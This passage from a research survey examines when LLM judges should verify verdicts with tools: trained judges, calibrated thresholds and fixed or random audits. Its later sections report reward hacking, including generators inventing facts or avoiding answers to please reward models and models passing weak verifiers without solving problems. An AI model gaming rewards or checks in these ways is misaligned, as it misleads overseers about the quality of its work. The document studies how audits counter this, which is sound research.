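In the test, the judge chose the best of 128 candidate solutions to each problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the chosen solution was right 72.4% of the time with the original model as judge, 77.4% with the two-pass judge without Python, and 79.0% with Python. On Gaokao2023, from Chinese university entrance exams, the figures were 51.9%, 55.1% and 57.4%. Python helped on both sets, adding 1.6 points on MATH500 (eight problems), but most of the gain came from the more careful reading.

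### Penalties for unneeded calls

Several methods reward or penalize the tool call itself. Most are designed for models that solve tasks, not for judges. The methods differ in how they define an unneeded call.

*Tool-R0* (2026) compares the model's calls with a reference list and reduces the reward for extra ones. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) gives credit only to the first call that meets a goal and counts later ones as duplicates. Both methods need someone to specify the useful calls beforehand. *Thinking with Programming Vision* compares attempts at the same task to find optional tools that raise the success rate, and rewards successful attempts that use them. This approach suits an evaluator better because it measures whether the tool helped this model on this task.

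Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Tool Use* why such penalties may be necessary. They trained a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which suit Python. The reward depended only on the final answer. In one version, every factual question carried a tag naming a web index as its source, but the tag was unrelated to whether the question needed a search.

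The model learned to search when the tag was present. On school mathematics problems that never needed a search, it searched 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it. Accuracy hardly differed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without) because the model could ignore the results and still solve the problem, so measuring only final accuracy would not have revealed the unnecessary searches.

The model developed these shortcuts for search, which it had learned to use well, but not for Python, where it made little progress. In a further test with a different tag, the effect was strong when at least 80% of the tagged training questions were factual and nearly vanished at 70%. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact cut-off is unreliable.

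Yang and colleagues then deducted 0.5 for each call that another model, GPT-5 Nano, labeled unnecessary. Searches on the mathematics problems fell almost to zero, and accuracy stayed about the same. They report the effect only for mathematics, so the penalty may also have discouraged searches that the factual questions needed.

The definition of an unnecessary call is a more serious problem for evaluators. GPT-5 Nano was instructed to count a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer without it, and to count double-checking as unnecessary. But an evaluator's checks are mostly double-checking. If an evaluator would wrongly give 14 October as the exhibition's opening date without a search, it needs the search, even if a more competent model would get the date right.

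TIR-Judge's hand-written rule could lead to a similar shortcut in the opposite direction. The rule discourages tool calls on all safety and helpfulness prompts, which make up 19% of the training data. The judge could easily learn not to run code on any conversational question, even when the answer contains a sum it can't do reliably without code. Xu and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened, because their benchmarks measure whether verdicts are right, and a missed sum on a chat prompt would look like any other error.

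### Measuring when a trained judge checks

Training could raise a judge's accuracy by improving its code, its reading of the results, its reasoning without tools, or its choices about when to check. Telling whether those choices improved requires the recognition rate $h$ and the needless-check rate $f$, and none of the three papers on trained judges reports them. Xu and colleagues don't give the share of cases in which TIR-Judge calls its tool, overall or by subject. Hu and colleagues describe lazy and excessive searching but don't compare the searches with the judge's unaided verdicts.

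Zhang and colleagues come nearest. They counted Python calls separately for right and wrong verdicts:

| | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean number of calls | 1.60 | 1.34 |
| Median number of calls | 1 | 0 |
| Calls that ran successfully | 88.2% | 87.3% |

At least half of the wrong verdicts involved no tool calls. Since the mean was 1.34, the rest must have averaged at least about 2.7. The judge's mistakes seem to fall into two groups, those it never checked and those it checked repeatedly without success. The code ran about equally often in both columns, so broken programs don't explain the difference.

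Zhang and colleagues conclude that right verdicts tend to benefit from somewhat more tool use. That doesn't follow from the counts, which cover only final verdicts. The evaluator may already have had the right verdict before it made a call, and some of the wrong verdicts it reached without calls may concern proofs that Python couldn't have tested. Problems that reduce to a calculation may also be both easier to judge and more likely to prompt a call.

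*ARCHER* (2026) does score the timing of tool calls separately, though for small models that solve problems rather than evaluate answers. The scoring depends on whether a problem's reference solution uses a calculator. If the solution doesn't use one, the model gets full tool credit for avoiding the calculator and loses 0.2 for using it. If the solution does use one, the model earns credit for making a call, for getting a result back and for agreeing with that result. The Tool Score is the average of these credits and is reported separately from the reward for the right answer.

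To tell when an evaluator needs a tool, we would have to compare its verdicts with those it reaches without one. Xu and colleagues' text-only judge can't supply these for TIR-Judge, because it was trained differently and would make different mistakes. But TIR-Judge has at most 8 billion parameters, so running it again without Python would take little compute compared with training it, and would show which of its verdicts had needed a check.

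## Letting a statistical threshold decide

TIR-Judge and the other trained judges had to learn when to check. Another approach leaves the judge unchanged and treats its confidence as an uncalibrated score. A developer uses cases with known answers to set a confidence threshold above which the judge's verdicts are reliable enough. The system then checks an output with tools only when the judge's confidence is below that threshold.

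The main advantage is that the judge's confidence doesn't have to be accurate. If a tenth of the verdicts it gives with 99% confidence are wrong, the developer can see this in the labelled cases and raise the threshold. The method also provides a stated limit on the error rate, unlike a prompt or a reward for right verdicts. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a use of the idea outside judging. KnowNo, a robot planner, scores possible next actions and keeps those above a calibrated threshold. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

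### Judges that could only accept or abstain

Selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its uncertainty is low, is older than LLM judges. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the classical thresholds for this method do not generally control the error rate among the answers the model gives.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gave pairwise judges such a guarantee. It prompts the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and measures the judge's confidence by how much the results agree. If its confidence is too low, a stronger judge takes over, and if no judge is confident enough, the system abstains.

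An experiment on summaries shows why the threshold needs a safety margin. The target was 90% agreement with human preferences. One baseline gave GPT-4-turbo the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration cases. It gave a verdict on 57.7% of cases, but met the target on new cases in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The full method, which adds a margin for chance and uses three judges of increasing strength, gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of splits.

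*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a single judge that reads each pair of responses in both orders, and averages the two preferences, so a judge that always prefers whichever response comes first is treated as undecided. The target error rate was 10% on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies. Taking the models' own probabilities at face value led to error rates of 18% to 25%. SCOPE kept the average error rate just under 10%, but Qwen2.5-7B then judged only 25% of the pairs and Llama-3.1-70B 54%.

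More recent methods choose among more than two responses, as in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), or combine several judges to get a better confidence score, as in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026). They still abstain or escalate when confidence is low. If confidence is low only because the judge lacks a fact, escalating wastes a person's time on something a search might settle.

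### Adding a search before abstention

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* puts a web search between acceptance and abstention. The judge first reads a question and an answer without tools and replies "True" or "False" with a short explanation. The system ignores the explanation when it measures uncertainty. It takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to the word "True", with $1-p$ for "False", and computes the entropy

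$$U = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

$U$ is 0 when the model is certain either way and about 0.69 when it is evenly split. If the museum judge gives "True" a probability of 97% for 14 October, $U$ is 0.13; at 60%, it is 0.67. The calculation requires access to the model's probabilities, which rules out some closed models.

If the unaided uncertainty $U_1$ is no higher than a threshold $t_1$, the verdict stands. Otherwise the system sends the original question to a search engine, adds the titles, snippets and addresses of the top three results to the prompt, and asks the same judge again. The judge does not choose when to search or what to search for. The new verdict stands if its uncertainty $U_2$ is no higher than a second threshold, $t_2$. Otherwise the judge abstains and the case is marked for human review.

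### Calibrating the two thresholds

The developer picks a target error rate $\alpha$ and an accepted risk $\delta$ that the calibration will mislead. Badshah and colleagues run both modes on every calibration case in advance. For any pair of thresholds they can then count the accepted verdicts, $m$, and the wrong ones among them, $w$. The observed error rate $w/m$ might be low by luck, so they use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934:

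$$\hat{R}^{\text{upper}} = \text{BetaInv}(1-\delta;\; w+1,\; m-w)$$

BetaInv is the quantile function of the beta distribution. The bound is the highest true error rate at which the probability of $w$ or fewer errors in $m$ verdicts is at least $\delta$. The developer considers only pairs of thresholds whose bound is at most $\alpha$ and uses the one that accepts the most verdicts.

Suppose there are 400 calibration cases, with $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$:

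| Thresholds | Accepted unaided | Accepted after search | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict $t_1$, no search | 100 | – | 4 | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Looser $t_1$, no search | 160 | – | 12 | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Strict $t_1$, with search | 100 | 220 | 22 | 6.9% | 9.7% |

Without search, the looser threshold fails. Its observed error rate is below 10%, but 160 verdicts are too few to rule out a true rate above the target. The judge would have to abstain on 300 of the 400 cases. With search, it looks up those 300, accepts 220 of the new verdicts and abstains on the other 80, so coverage rises from 25% to 80%.

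Small samples make strict targets hard to meet. Even with no errors, the developer needs 29 accepted verdicts to establish a 10% limit and 59 to establish a 5% limit.

The threshold guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of accepted verdicts on similar cases are wrong. This guarantee treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike, and it doesn't specify how many cases will get a verdict. *CS-WCP* (2026) cautions that a related guarantee doesn't establish that a judge is unbiased, accurate or fit to decide alone.

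The bound also holds only for a pair of thresholds chosen beforehand, but the developer tries many pairs and keeps the best, which makes it more likely that a pair qualifies by chance. Jung and colleagues avoid this by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest down, and stopping at the first failure. Pairs of thresholds have no natural order of this kind. To cover the whole search, Badshah and colleagues would have to divide $\delta$ by the number of pairs. With 20 candidate values for each threshold, the example would have 400 pairs. The bound for the last row would then rise from 9.7% to about 13.5%, and the pair would no longer qualify.

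In their experiments with Qwen3-8B as both generator and judge, this correction reduced coverage from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA at a 10% target, and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA at a 20% target. They therefore leave it out of their main results and argue, probably rightly, that it is much too harsh because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of generator, judge and dataset. However, an average over 100 random splits is weaker evidence than the share of splits that met the target. The guarantee concerns that share, and Jung and colleagues measured it.

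### Coverage and error rates

The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions (real search queries) and PopQA (questions about people, places and things, many of them obscure). Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B generated the answers. The judges were three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each split used half of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

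The table shows Qwen3-8B judging its own answers with a target of 20%. The two columns for all verdicts give the error rate with no abstention.

| Dataset | Error, all verdicts unaided | Error, all verdicts after search | Coverage, unaided mode only | Coverage, both modes | Error among accepted, both modes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 29% | 16% | 59% | 100% | 16% |
| Natural Questions | 46% | 21% | 7% | 82% | 18% |
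| PopQA | 56% | 12% | 3% | 100% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 42% | 24% | 5% | 74% | 18% |

The gains over a judge that can only accept or abstain were very large, but they were smaller on answers from Llama-3.1-70B, where the best judge covered 53% of HotpotQA. At a strict target of 5%, no judge covered more than 21% of any dataset.

These results are good evidence for searching, but much weaker evidence for choosing when to search. On TriviaQA and PopQA, this judge would have met the 20% target without either threshold, by searching for every question and accepting every verdict. Its error rates would have been 16% and 12%, the same as with both thresholds. The first threshold can reduce the number of searches, but the reduction depends on the judge. On TriviaQA at the same target, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of cases without a search, while Qwen3-4B settled only 9%. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA,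 every judge relied mostly on search.

The calibration maximises the number of accepted verdicts and isn't designed to save searches either. It has no term for $c$, the cost of a check in the earlier cost threshold. If several pairs accept equally many verdicts, the published algorithm keeps the one with the strictest $t_1$, which leads to the most searches.

Badshah and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from the evidence. When they asked the judge a second time whether its verdict was right, without new information, coverage of HotpotQA at the 20% target rose only from 5% to 7%. But when they used the search-mode prompt without any search results, coverage was 57% according to their table, compared with 74% with real results. They write that no version without retrieval exceeded 7%, so either the text or the table is wrong. If the table is right, much of the gain on HotpotQA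 came from the wording of the prompt. The prompt tells the judge to rely on the search results, and their absence may make it less likely to accept a wrong answer.

### The price of a weak signal

The guarantee holds even if entropy is a poor measure of doubt, because the bound uses only counts of accepted and wrong verdicts. If entropy doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, there will be too many errors for the thresholds to pass. The judge then accepts fewer verdicts, but those it accepts still meet the target.

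Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out the minimum price. If a share $\mu$ of all verdicts is wrong and the target is lower, any valid method must abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of the cases. For a judge with 200 wrong verdicts in 1,000 and a 10% target, this is 11.1%. A perfect signal would withhold 111 of the wrong verdicts and leave 89 among the other 889. An imperfect signal also withholds right verdicts, so it has to withhold more in total. With a signal that carries no information, every threshold leaves 20% of the accepted verdicts wrong, and the judge can only abstain on everything.

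For HotpotQA in the table above, Kotte's formula gives a minimum abstention rate of 5% if the judge searches for every question. The two-mode system abstained on 26%. The safety margin explains some of that gap, but a better signal recovered most of the lost coverage. Badshah and colleagues fine-tuned a small add-on to the judge to predict whether its verdict was right. Using this prediction instead of entropy raised coverage from 74% to 95%, and from 4% to 44% at a 10% error target. The error rate stayed within the target in both cases.

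When a judge can search, a weak unaided signal mainly leads to more searches. If $U_1$ can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and too many of the unaided verdicts are wrong, $t_1$ has to be so strict that the judge searches in nearly every case. The recognition rate $h$ and the needless-check rate $f$ then both approach 1, as they would if the judge always searched. The judge abstains more only if $U_2$ is a poor signal too. Retrieval can also make the judge less certain, as it did on 14% to 29% of questions, depending on the dataset.

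### Similar cases and correct labels

The proof assumes that calibration cases and later cases come from the same source, so a threshold calibrated on trivia has no guarantee on questions about museum opening dates. Badshah and colleagues say that any change of task, generator or judge requires a new calibration. A developer who updates the generator every few weeks would have to label a new calibration set each time.

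They did test the thresholds against changes in the web, by repeating the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later. The overlap between the old and new top three pages was only 0.47 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the old thresholds still kept the average error rate below the target. This suggests that the thresholds can tolerate changes in search results, though the questions were the same and most of their answers don't change. Applying thresholds to different questions is riskier. Kotte tested 16 transfers to datasets on which the model's overall error rate was above the target, and in 14 of them the error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the limit.

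The guarantee also depends on the labels, though wrong labels don't always weaken it. If a judge is wrong on 10% of cases and a random 5% of the labels are wrong, the judge will appear to be wrong on 14%, so the thresholds will be stricter than necessary. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that noisy labels usually make a related method more cautious too, although adversarial noise can be an exception.

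Errors that the judge shares with the labels are more dangerous. If the reference answer still gives 14 October, the calibration counts a judge that accepts that date as right and treats its confidence as justified. In the main experiments of Badshah and colleagues, another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced the labels by comparing each answer with the reference. Three of the four judges belong to the same model family as Qwen2.5-7B and may misread answers in the same way. The choice of labels can also greatly change how many cases a judge covers. On Natural Questions with a 15% error target, Qwen3-14B covered 56% of cases under these labels and none when a right answer had to match the reference exactly. Exact matching is a crude standard, but the error rate stayed within the target under both sets of labels, because each calibration was tested against its own labels.

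### Confident errors inside a good average

The limit applies to all accepted verdicts together, so the error rate among unaided verdicts can be much higher than the target. In the calibration example, 4 of the 100 unaided verdicts were wrong, as were 18 of the 220 that followed a search. If 14 unaided verdicts and 8 of the others had been wrong instead, the total would still be 22 errors in 320 and the bound would still be 9.7%, so the thresholds would qualify despite a 14% error rate among unaided verdicts.

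The overall error rate can also hide a high error rate on one kind of question. Suppose the judge accepts 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 concern the dates of events. It is wrong on 40 of those and on 45 of the other 900. The overall error rate is 8.5%, which meets a 10% target, but 40% of the verdicts on dates are wrong. If the judge is overconfident about dates, the system won't check those verdicts with a search. A stricter target might not help much, because lowering $t_1$ sends the judge's doubtful verdicts to the search engine first and its confident errors last.

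Qwen3-14B made such an error in one of the paper's examples. It accepted Steve Carell as the voice of a SpongeBob character played by Johnny Depp, and called this a "well-documented fact". With search results, it gave the correct verdict. But Badshah and colleagues ran both modes on every question, so the example doesn't show that the threshold would have led to a search.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested thresholds for deciding whether a model should answer a science exam question or abstain. After the mix of easy and hard questions changed, a single threshold exceeded a 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials. They propose separate thresholds for each group of questions. In their main test, where the mix stayed the same, a single threshold exceeded the limit in about a tenth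 of trials. Separate thresholds eliminated these violations for two of three models, but Qwen3-4B answered only 48% of the questions instead of 85%.

Separate thresholds would help the museum judge only if the developer had made event dates a group. Salem and colleagues require at least 30 calibration cases in each group, and with so few, a single error is enough to miss a 10% limit. The developer would need to know in advance which kinds of claim the judge gets confidently wrong, and to collect enough labelled examples of each. A developer who already knew that dates were a problem might find it simpler to have the judge search for every date.

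## Fixing in advance what gets checked

The main argument for deciding in advance what gets checked is that an evaluator's overconfidence doesn't affect a rule a developer has already written. Such a rule can have the evaluator check everything of a given kind, send each case to a particular tool based on its type, or check a random share of all responses.

### Checking everything of one kind

A developer who writes this sort of rule needs to know how often the evaluator is wrong about a kind of claim, but not which of its verdicts are doubtful. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 event dates without tools and gets 25 wrong. As in the earlier example, a search corrects 60% of wrong verdicts on dates and turns 10% of right ones wrong. Searching for all 100 dates corrects 15 verdicts and makes 7 or 8 others wrong, which leaves 17 or 18 wrong. An evaluator that chose when to search, and searched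 only when its verdict was wrong, would have to recognise half of its wrong verdicts to do as well. But it would make only 12 or 13 searches, so the rule makes most sense where searches are cheap or the evaluator is often confidently wrong.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) compares fixed checks with a judge that chooses its own evidence. Its benchmark is a set of 1,000 tasks for AI agents that operate desktop software through the screen. Each of the 33 applications has a verifier, a program that reads the application's files, databases and settings directly. After an agent finishes a task, the verifier runs a fixed list of checks, about seven on average. For a spreadsheet task, one check might be whether a certain cell contains a formula.

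The judge was a language model that read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions. For each requirement, it picked the steps most likely to hold evidence and looked at their screenshots, and it could request more. The verifier agreed with human annotators on 113 of the 120 attempts, and the judge agreed with them on 95.

Much of the difference came from facts that a screenshot doesn't show clearly. In one case, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed both words into one. The sheet looked about right in the image, but the workbook file recorded what each cell contained. In tasks that use a terminal, the decisive error message may have scrolled out of view, or the agent may have failed to create an output file. The verifier can check for the file, but the judge has to infer its absence from the visible part of the terminal.

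So the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the judge choose. A judge with access to the workbook might have opened it and found the mistake. The tasks also favoured the verifiers, because Wei and colleagues selected ones that a program could check. The verifiers had also been through a round of repairs. Before the repairs, they agreed with the annotators 85.2% of the time on the same 120 attempts, only six points more than the judge.

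### Sending each case to a tool by type

A rule can also determine which tool the model uses. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) describes an evaluator that checks every solution in two stages. In the first, the model lists the problem's conditions, divides the solution into steps and reads them for gaps or contradictions. In the second, it calls a tool suited to the type of reasoning: a Python interpreter for mathematics, a symbolic solver for logic, or a search engine for everyday knowledge. It runs the second stage even if the solution reads well.

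In one VerifiAgent example, the problem asks for the smallest $n$ such that exactly half of the fractions $1/1, 1/2, \ldots, 1/n$ have terminating decimals. The generator found six such fractions up to $1/10$, wrongly took six to be half of ten, and answered 10. In its first stage, VerifiAgent repeated this error and judged that each step followed logically. It then ran a Python program, which returned 12, and rejected the solution. An evaluator that used tools only when it was still in doubt after a careful reading would probably have accepted 10.

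The same rule also leads to checks that add little. When asked whether more people visit Taco Bell than Roy Rogers each year, the generator answered yes, reasoning that Taco Bell has over 7,000 restaurants and Roy Rogers has about 50. VerifiAgent searched for both numbers before it agreed.

You and colleagues class this as selection by a fixed rule, while Han and colleagues say the model selects its tools autonomously. Both are partly right, because the model has to use a tool but identifies the type of reasoning, picks the tool and decides how many calls to make. It used Python for 98.6% of tool calls on a set of mathematics problems, the solver for all calls on a set of logic problems, and search for all calls on a set of everyday questions. A lookup table would have made nearly the same choices on these three datasets. On a fourth, which mixes types of reasoning, the model used Python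 for 84.5% of calls, the solver for 11.2% and search for 4.3%. These shares don't show how often the tool was the right one for the problem.

*Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that judges whether an agent has completed a task. The system turns the task into a checklist of yes/no questions and routes each one separately. For each question, it retrieves relevant passages from the log of the agent's work. A language model then classifies the question as factual if the answer depends on knowledge from outside the log, and otherwise as logical. A second call divides the logical questions into reasoning and coding. Factual and coding questions go to a group of agents that can browse the web and run programs. A language model answers each reasoning question in a single reply, without tools.

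The developers fixed how each class of question is handled, but a model decides which class a question belongs to. If it misclassifies a question, the tool check may not run. In one printed example, the agent had to write a Python function that fills in missing values, standardises a table and draws a heatmap. The checklist included questions about whether the function replaced missing values with the column average and whether it returned both the table and the heatmap. The system classed these as reasoning questions and answered them by reading the code. Reading may have been enough here, but a rule was meant to send questions about code to an interpreter, and these questions weren't sent.

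The measured gains are small. The system agreed with human evaluators on 26 of 42 general tasks and 28 of 38 programming tasks, while a GPT-4o judge that saw only the final output agreed with them on 24 in each set. The agent had completed 28 of the 38 programming tasks, so a judge that accepted everything would also have agreed with the evaluators on 28.

### How unchecked answers shape the generator

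The discussion so far has assumed that verdicts do not affect the generator. If developers use verdicts as training rewards, training can make the generator produce more of any kind of poor answer that the evaluator tends to leave unchecked, even if the generator has no information about the evaluator.

A simple calculation, which doesn't come from any of the papers, shows how much checking would prevent this. Suppose honest work on a task earns the reward with probability $g$. An empty but plausible answer earns it unless the evaluator checks the answer and the check exposes it. If the evaluator checks a share $p$ of such answers and a check exposes a share $d$ of those, the empty answer earns the reward with probability $1 - pd$. Honest work earns more on average when

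$$p > \frac{1 - g}{d}$$

If good work earns the reward 70% of the time and checks never fail, the evaluator has to check at least 30% of the empty answers. If a check catches only four in five, it has to check at least 37.5%. The requirement rises steeply on harder tasks:

| Honest work earns the reward | Checks needed if they never fail | Checks needed if they catch four in five |
| --- | --- | --- |
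| 90% of the time | 10% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 100% |

These are shares of the empty answers, so the evaluator's overall rate of checking can be misleading. An evaluator might check 40% of all responses but only 5% of those that look convincing, and a convincing empty answer would then earn the reward 95% of the time. A random check avoids this problem because it is equally likely to fall on every kind of answer. (The calculation leaves out any penalty. If an exposed answer lost as much as an accepted one gained, the 30% in the table would fall to 15%.)

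Economists study this kind of situation as an inspection game, in which one party decides whether to comply with a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. If the first party always complies, inspections find nothing, so the inspector has a reason to stop. Once inspections stop, the first party no longer has a reason to comply. Suppose an inspection costs $1 and catching a violation is worth $20. In equilibrium, 5% of cases are violations, because at that rate the expected gain from an inspection equals its cost.

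A harsher penalty makes violations less tempting, but the inspector then inspects less, so the violation rate stays at 5%. This is called the "paradox of penalties". *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same result in a model of an AI solver and an AI auditor, where how often the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

An evaluator trained to avoid needless checks is in the same position as the inspector. As the generator improves, more of the evaluator's checks become needless, so training teaches it to make fewer. A developer who sets the rate of checking in advance can keep it high enough even after the checks stop finding errors.

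### Experiments with checks during training

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small generators, of 1 to 2 billion parameters, against reward models, which score responses without using tools or verifying facts. They then measured the real improvement with better reward models and found that between 41% and 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality.

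The generators learned different behaviour depending on the reward model. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and the generators trained on it invented information about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, a modest increase from 83% and 95% before this training. The other gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. Generators trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

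The researchers then added audits, which replaced the reward model's score with the more reliable one and imposed a penalty if the reward model's score was much too high. They varied the audit rate and the size of the penalty together to keep the expected penalty constant. Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, which were barely better than no audits. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the generator's win rate by about four percentage points.

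Wang and colleagues also compared random audits with audits triggered when the disagreement between two reward models passed a threshold. The two methods were about equally efficient per audit. With the threshold, slightly more training outputs than expected fell just below it. The effect was small, and Wang and colleagues call it a first sign. But such a shift would be a serious problem for statistical thresholds, whose guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases.

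Random checks did much worse than targeted ones in an experiment with programming problems. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a model on a weak check that some answers can pass without solving the problem. They could run a stronger check on only a third of the answers that passed. At the start, about 24% of all answers passed the weak check without being correct. With random checks of single answers, that share rose to 46–56% by the last ten steps of training. When a rule targeted the checks, under the same limit and penalty, the share fell to nearly zero within about ten steps, and training used about half as many strong checks.

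The rule was to check the problems with the fewest passing attempts first. GRPO, the training method used here, gives the most reinforcement to a wrong answer that passes when few other attempts at the same problem do. The rewards suggest another reason why random checks failed. An accepted answer earned 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5, and an answer exposed by the strong check −2.5. With a 33% chance of a strong check, a wrong answer that passed the weak one earned about 1.5 on average. Honest work would earn more only on problems the model could solve at least 34% of the time, and the rule selects roughly the problems harder than that.

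In a second set of tasks, random checks did reduce such answers when Li and colleagues increased the penalty to make up for the low rate of checking. But accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 points lower than with the targeted rule, because rare, large penalties made training erratic. Wang and colleagues similarly found that mild, frequent audits work better than rare, severe ones.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a model that had to replace every digit in a sequence and a verifier that checked only the last two. Training on the verifier alone raised the reward while correctness fell. Auditing 25%, 50% or 100% of accepted answers at random was enough to make the model correct more often. This task is much simpler than programming, so auditing a quarter of accepted answers may not be enough elsewhere.

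None of these experiments trained a generator against a judge that chose when to call a tool. They support the view that training moves a generator towards output that goes unchecked, and that the pattern of checks matters as well as their number. It is still unknown whether a tool-using judge's own choices would leave a large enough gap in checking for this to happen. Li and colleagues' results also favour a fixed rule over random checks, but their rule needs several attempts at each problem, which an evaluator in ordinary use rarely has.

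### Costs, gaps and wrong tests

The obvious objection to fixed checks is their cost. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o answer mathematics problems until VerifiAgent accepted an answer, the average cost per problem rose from $0.018 to $0.047. On logic problems it rose eightfold, from $0.003 to $0.024. GPT-4o needed only about one and a half attempts per problem, so most of the increase paid for checking rather than extra answers.

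Some requirements can't be checked by a program, and Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks for this reason. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes. Seventeen is small next to 1,000, but the project was designed to produce tasks that programs could check, and ordinary requests to a language model include many more for essays and advice. A rule can still send an essay's factual claims to a search engine, but the evaluator then has to interpret the results, so the rule fixes only part of the decision in advance.

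A rule can also fail on new kinds of cases. For example, one that looks for dates will miss the claim that an exhibition "opens the week after half-term". Auto-Eval Judge had trouble with role-play tasks. When a task cast the agent as a vampire hunter sent to a village, the judge wrote checklist questions such as whether the agent had travelled there, which can't be answered from the log of the agent's work. A more flexible evaluator might recognise that the journey is fictional, although a language model, not a fixed rule, wrote these questions.

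A fixed test can also be wrong, and it will be wrong every time. Wei and colleagues found 76 cases of verifier error in 450 trial runs on fairly simple tasks. In one, an agent had correctly tagged three photographs in darktable, an image editor. The verifier looked for the tags in a database file where the program no longer stored them, got an error, and counted four completed requirements as failures. In training, an error like this would consistently penalise the right behaviour.

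A developer who finds an error in a verifier can repair it once for all later cases. Correcting a model's tendency to rely on memory for dates is much harder. Wei and colleagues had a language model judge the same runs as the verifiers and investigated the disagreements. They repaired 68 of the 76 errors in at most three rounds. But the repairs depended on the language model, which could choose what to check, even though it was less accurate overall than the repaired verifiers.

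### A fixed minimum with free choice above it

A developer can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum amount of checking and letting the evaluator add checks where it sees a reason to. The minimum can be a list of claims that always need a tool, a random share of everything, or both.

In the worked example, the evaluator with poor self-knowledge checks 220 of 1,000 responses and has a final error rate of 16%. If the developer also has it check a random quarter of the other 780, that adds 195 checks. On average, 35 of these are on responses it had judged wrongly, and they correct 28 of those verdicts. The other 160 checks make 8 right verdicts wrong. The error rate falls to 14%, with nearly twice as many checks.

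This is a small gain for the extra checking if accuracy on those 1,000 responses is all that matters. But the random checks also expose overconfidence, as they do in Kiyani and colleagues' system with two verifiers. A developer who found errors in 35 of the 195 cases would know that the evaluator was skipping too many checks, and could look for a pattern in the errors. If most concerned event dates, a rule that dates must be checked would take much less checking than a larger random share. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* proposes a hidden random review of outputs that the auditor didn't flag, for much the same reason.

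In training, the minimum has to be higher. If the evaluator already checks 10% of convincing empty answers, randomly checking 22% of the rest brings the total to the 30% in the earlier calculation. But the developer can't rely on that 10%, because the generator may move towards answers that the evaluator never chooses to check. Random checks would then have to cover 30% of these answers by themselves, and more if checks sometimes miss a bad answer. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies for several such settings but leaves imperfect checks as an open problem.

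## Do evaluators know when they need to check?

Positions on who should decide when to check differ first on a factual question: whether an evaluator can tell its wrong verdicts from its right ones before it checks any of them. Each position implies something about the recognition rate $h$, which is the share of wrong unaided verdicts that the evaluator checks, and the needless-check rate $f$, which is the share of right ones that it checks.

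If evaluators should decide for themselves, $h$ ought to be well above $f$ with only a prompt, and the gap ought to widen as models improve. If they need training, the gap ought to be small at first and larger after practice on similar cases. A statistical threshold needs some signal in the model that separates right verdicts from wrong ones, but the model doesn't have to act on that signal. Fixed rules make the most sense if the worst errors are confident ones, because $h$ then stays low under any prompt or threshold.

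The studies in this section measured parts of what $h$ requires, but none measured $h$ and $f$ for an evaluator with tools. In the museum case, the evaluator has to suspect that 14 October may be wrong, realise that a web search could settle the date, and run the search. If it manages each step in 80% of the cases that reach that step, its recognition rate is only 51%.

### Doubt about the verdict

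Judges are overconfident on average. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' stated confidence significantly exceeds their accuracy, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) treats this as well known. An evaluator told to search when unsure will therefore tend to search too rarely.

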